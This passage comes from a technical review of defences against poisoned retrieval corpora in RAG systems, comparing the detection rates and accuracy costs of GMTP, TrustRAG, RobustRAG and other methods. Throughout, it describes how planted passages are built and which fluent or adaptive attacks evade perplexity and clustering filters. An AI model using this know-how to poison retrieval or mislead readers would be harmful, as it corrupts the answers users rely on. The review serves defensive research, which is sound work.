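| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 68% | 0% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 73% | 0% | 9% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 63% | 2% | 4% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the planted documents, but the paper's claim that the loss in ordinary retrieval was minimal is hard to accept. With ANCE, RAGPart lost two thirds of the successful searches. RAGMask lost fewer, but its two columns come from different mask lengths, so they don't show what a single configuration would achieve.

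A separate test on FiQA did use matching configurations and gave a better result. The best configuration lowered retrieval of planted documents from 95% to 9%, but retrieval of relevant ones only from 74% to 71%. It was selected from a grid of settings, so it might do somewhat worse on new data.

Neither method is meant to stop an on-topic falsehood. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that puts Mount Everest in Spain. Deleting the words that make a document resemble the question would damage a correct document as well as this one. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can separate the false document from the correct one, because the retriever has no way to check which statement is true. They acknowledge that a retriever trained to distinguish near-identical right and wrong answers might do better, but it would need to have learned the facts in some form.

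### Detecting unnatural text

The oldest filters look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as strings of unrelated tokens. Such text has high perplexity. Using GPT-2, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that clean Natural Questions passages had an average perplexity of 143, while passages with gradient-optimised text for Contriever averaged 989. But passages with the question added averaged 119, and fluent paraphrases written by a model trained to make them retrievable averaged 74. A filter that removes the passages with the highest perplexity would remove clean passages before either of these attacks.

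Studies disagree about whether perplexity filters catch the optimised version of *PoisonedRAG*. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most planted passages also flagged many clean ones. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the planted passages with almost no loss of ordinary retrieval.

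The measurements may explain part of the difference. Zou and colleagues say they calculated perplexity with cl100k_base, a tokeniser from OpenAI's tiktoken library. A tokeniser splits text into tokens but doesn't predict them, so it is unclear what their scores represent. The two teams also attacked different retrievers, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that text optimised for some retrievers looks much stranger than text optimised for others.

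The perplexity filter often fails against attackers who aim for fluency. Kim and colleagues tested AdvDecoding, which uses a language model to choose natural-looking words that also raise similarity. The filter removed 55% of AdvDecoding's retrieved passages on Natural Questions and 21% on MS MARCO. Chang and colleagues found that their fragments initially had higher perplexity than clean text, but that an adaptive attacker could lower it below that of clean documents and still get the fragments retrieved.

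Another early filter removes passages with unusually long vectors. It performed well with Contriever, where optimised passages often have such vectors. But with DPR, a retriever that uses separate encoders for questions and passages, it removed at most 2% of the *PoisonedRAG* passages.

Kim and colleagues' own method, GMTP, checks only the tokens that contribute most to retrieval. It uses the retriever's gradient to pick up to ten of them, hides each in turn, and asks BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, how probable the original token was. The average of the five lowest probabilities is the passage's score. GMTP removes the passage if

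$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \Pr(t_i \mid \text{rest of passage}) < 0.1\,\bar P$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_5$ are those five tokens and $\bar P$ is the average score of passages known to be relevant. On Natural Questions, relevant passages averaged about 29%, which puts the cut-off near 3%. The optimised passages averaged 0.02%. Even AdvDecoding passages scored far below the cut-off, presumably because the need for similarity limited the choice of natural words.

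Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with two defences that act mainly after retrieval, RobustRAG and TrustRAG. They planted five optimised *PoisonedRAG* passages per question, retrieved ten passages with DPR, and used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the reader. "Clean" is the accuracy without an attack, and "attacked" is the attack success rate:

| Defence | Natural Questions: clean | attacked | HotpotQA: clean | attacked | MS MARCO: clean | attacked |
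|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 80.0% | 34.5% | 89.5% | 45.0% | 72.5% |
| RobustRAG | 38.5% | 54.0% | 26.5% | 86.0% | 29.5% | 46.0% |
| TrustRAG | 36.0% | 11.5% | 24.0% | 16.5% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GMTP | 56.5% | 3.5% | 35.5% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 4.5% |

GMTP removed nearly every planted passage, so the remaining successes are probably cases where the reader would have given the same wrong answer without the attack.

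GMTP's effect on ordinary retrieval is less clear. The paper measures it with nDCG@10, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. On MS MARCO without an attack, GMTP lowered the score from 0.171 to either 0.132 or 0.114; the paper reports both values for what should be the same condition. Rare but important words can have low probabilities in legitimate text too, so the losses may mostly affect passages about obscure names and technical subjects.

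These results against optimised text are impressive, but Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on naturally written falsehoods, which they acknowledge it may miss. They add that an attacker can't be sure such text will be retrieved without optimising it. But retrievers often return plain falsehoods anyway, and an attacker can make retrieval likelier by copying the question into the passage. The question is made of ordinary words, so it should pass GMTP's check.

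### Detecting groups and effects on the reader

Passages planted for the same question tend to resemble each other, which gives defenders another clue. Zou and colleagues found that removing exact duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each of their falsehoods differently. Clustering methods instead look for passages whose vectors lie close together. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the corpus before retrieval and excludes documents packed too tightly around the centre of a cluster. This kind of filter could also remove legitimate near-duplicates, such as copies of one news-agency report.

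*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) clusters only the passages that the retriever returns. A single planted passage has no other planted passages to cluster with, so by design such cases are handled at a later stage. With one *PoisonedRAG* passage per question and Mistral-Nemo-12B as the reader, clustering alone lowered attack success from 51% to 40% on Natural Questions and from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA, but left it about the same on MS MARCO.

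In the second stage, the reader generates text about the question from its internal knowledge, compares this with the passages, and selects which source to use. Adding this stage reduced attack success to 11–13% on the three datasets, and accuracy on clean data matched that of an undefended system.

The second stage relies on the reader model's own knowledge, and these questions suit that approach. Mistral-Nemo-12B answered 70% of the Natural Questions correctly without retrieval and 69% with it, so it could disregard the passages without losing accuracy. By contrast, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost between 30% and 43% of its clean accuracy under TrustRAG in Kim and colleagues' comparison. Operators often add retrieval because the model lacks the information, such as a company's internal records or last week's news. For those questions, the reader has little knowledge against which to check a planted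 passage.

A defender can also look for signs of an attack inside the reader. RevPRAG, cited in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), analyses activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. It doesn't need the planted text to look strange, so it could in principle detect a fluent falsehood that passes every retrieval filter. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs usually don't provide. A detector trained on one reader or one style of attack may also fail on another, so it needs testing on falsehoods that differ from its training examples.

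### Answering from passages separately

If a planted passage reaches the reader, the defender can still limit its influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the reader answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't affect how the reader interprets the other passages.

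For free-form questions, one version collects the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the common keywords and asks the reader to answer from those alone. In the main setting, when all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers. A single passage that falsely places Vienna on the Rhine then can't get "Rhine" into the final prompt unless another answer also mentions it. If five or fewer passages yield an answer, one mention is enough. Another version combines the reader's predictions for each next token instead of keywords.

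Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the planted passages contain. The proof is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where each passage gets one vote. Suppose the reader receives k passages, m of them planted. The remaining k − m clean passages give $v_1$ votes to the leading answer and $v_2$ to the runner-up. The leader is certain to win if

$$v_1 - v_2 > m$$

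because the attacker can add at most m votes to the runner-up. With ten passages and one planted, a clean vote of five to two is safe. With three planted and a clean vote of four to one, the attacker can force a tie, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee therefore requires an upper limit on how many planted passages the retriever returns. RobustRAG does not enforce that limit. Xiang and colleagues mostly assume one planted passage in ten, arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a trusted search engine. The guarantee weakens as that number grows and disappears at five of ten, because clean passages no longer outnumber planted ones.

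With one planted passage in ten, defenders could certify correct answers for 26% to 36% of Natural Questions queries with two small open readers. Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation had a certified accuracy of 26%, but it answered 61% correctly without an attack and 64% under the *PoisonedRAG* attack. The certified figure is much lower because it accounts for every possible planted passage, including ones that no known attack would produce.

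Kim and colleagues tested RobustRAG by planting five passages per question and retrieving ten. If all five planted passages were retrieved, RobustRAG's guarantee was empty. The attack succeeded on 86% of HotpotQA questions, which does not contradict the proof but shows how much depends on the assumption about m.

Separate answering also makes it harder to combine facts from different passages. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions answerable from a single passage, and found little loss of accuracy on short answers in most cases. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, Zhou and colleagues found that keyword aggregation lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 54%, below the 57% that the same reader scored without retrieval. Both comparisons that make RobustRAG look weak come from teams promoting rival defences, though one would expect a loss on this kind of question from its design.

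Separate answering took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in their tests. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining it with a retrieval-stage defence that first reduces the number of planted passages. This filter wouldn't have to catch every planted passage if separate answering can safely tolerate one or two.

### Limiting the attacker's share of the results

An operator can also limit m by controlling where passages come from. If the reader may receive at most one passage from each website or email sender, m can't exceed the number of sites or senders the attacker controls. A company could also restrict who can write to its main index and keep incoming email in a separate one. These measures apply to fluent falsehoods as well as optimised strings, because they don't depend on what the text says.

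Source controls also exclude useful material, and a trusted platform can host untrusted text, such as the comments and forum posts that deep-research agents retrieve. A search engine may rank a malicious page highly when few other pages cover the subject, so trust in the engine doesn't guarantee a small m for every question. Insiders with legitimate write access remain a problem. Researchers seem to have measured these controls much less than text filters, so claims about their effect on attack success rest largely on reasoning.

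An operator can also add good, clean passages on important questions. This probably helps most on obscure subjects, where a planted passage might otherwise have no competition, but nobody can prepare for every question users might ask.

Retrieving more passages is less reliable by itself, because attack success falls only slowly as k grows. With RobustRAG, however, clean accuracy and certified accuracy both rose as k increased from 2 to 20 with the number of planted passages fixed, though they improved little beyond 10. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately, so the extra clean passages count against the planted ones if they contain useful information and the larger k doesn't admit more planted text.

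Operators are unlikely to discover a targeted attack through routine quality checks. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that their planted passages did not target. The retriever returned a planted passage for 0.3% of them in the black-box attack and 0.9% in the white-box attack, and the answer changed for 0% and 0.4%, respectively. A system can therefore perform normally on a random sample of questions while giving the attacker's answer to the few that are targeted. To find planted passages, operators need to test the questions that an attacker would have a reason to target.

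### How to test a defence

A defence can appear effective because the attack would have failed anyway. Let r be the retrieval rate without the defence, d the share of retrieved planted passages that a filter removes, and g the chance that a remaining passage misleads the reader. With one planted passage per question,

$$\Pr(\text{success with filter}) = r\,(1-d)\,g$$

if the filter removes persuasive and unpersuasive passages equally often. Suppose an experimenter tests a reader-only attack with r = 0.04 and g = 0.9. The attack succeeds 3.6% of the time even if the filter removes nothing. Against an attack with r = 0.95 and the same g, that useless filter would allow a success rate of about 86%. Reporting only the low success rate from the reader-only test would credit the filter with what the retriever did.

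Reporting success with and without the defence reveals this problem, but a reader-only attack is still a poor test because few planted passages reach the filter. At r = 0.04, 100 target questions would give about four cases for estimating d. Placing the passages directly in the reader's context gives more cases, but they may not resemble passages that would be retrieved in a real attack. A filter could learn to recognise bare instructions or strings optimised for the reader, then miss the same content inside a passage written to resemble the question. Text added for retrieval can also make an injected instruction more effective, so an in-context test with the bare instruction may underestimate the strength of the attack.

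Some published tests include attacks on both the retriever and the reader. Kim and colleagues tested GMTP against *Phantom*, whose passages contain one string for the retriever and another for the reader. Without a defence, the attack made the reader refuse to answer 24% of Natural Questions queries and 60% of HotpotQA queries. GMTP removed every planted passage that had reached the top ten, and the rates fell to 0.5% and 0%. This is better evidence than a test of the reader alone. But both strings are optimised text, so the result is weak evidence of how GMTP would handle fluent attacks such as ToxicRAG and CorruptRAG.

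The attack also needs to be strong when no defence is in place. Pathmanathan and colleagues limited the search behind their gradient-based attack to save computation, and it got planted documents retrieved for only 18% of Natural Questions queries with Multilingual E5. In a smaller test with a longer search, the rate was 90% without a defence and at most 2% with either RAGPart or RAGMask. This second test makes their case much more convincing, because a fall from 18% to zero leaves open whether the defences can stop a strong attack.

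None of this shows how a defence performs against an attacker who knows about it. *Phantom* was not designed to evade GMTP, and Pathmanathan and colleagues optimised their attacks against undefended retrievers. They argue that an attack adapted to RAGPart would be difficult to build, but did not try to build one. Chang and colleagues tested adaptive attackers and found that the initial benefits of paraphrasing and perplexity filtering disappeared. RobustRAG's guarantee covers attackers who know the defence, as long as its limit on m holds.

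For a useful comparison, experimenters would need to test optimised fragments, copied questions and natural falsehoods on the same system, with one planted passage and with several. They would need to let each attacker adapt to the defence and report how often planted passages reach the reader, how often those passages change the answer, and how many correct answers the system loses because of the defence when nobody is attacking. The test without an attack should include questions that the reader can't answer from memory, since otherwise a defence that mostly ignores retrieved passages can look both safe and accurate.
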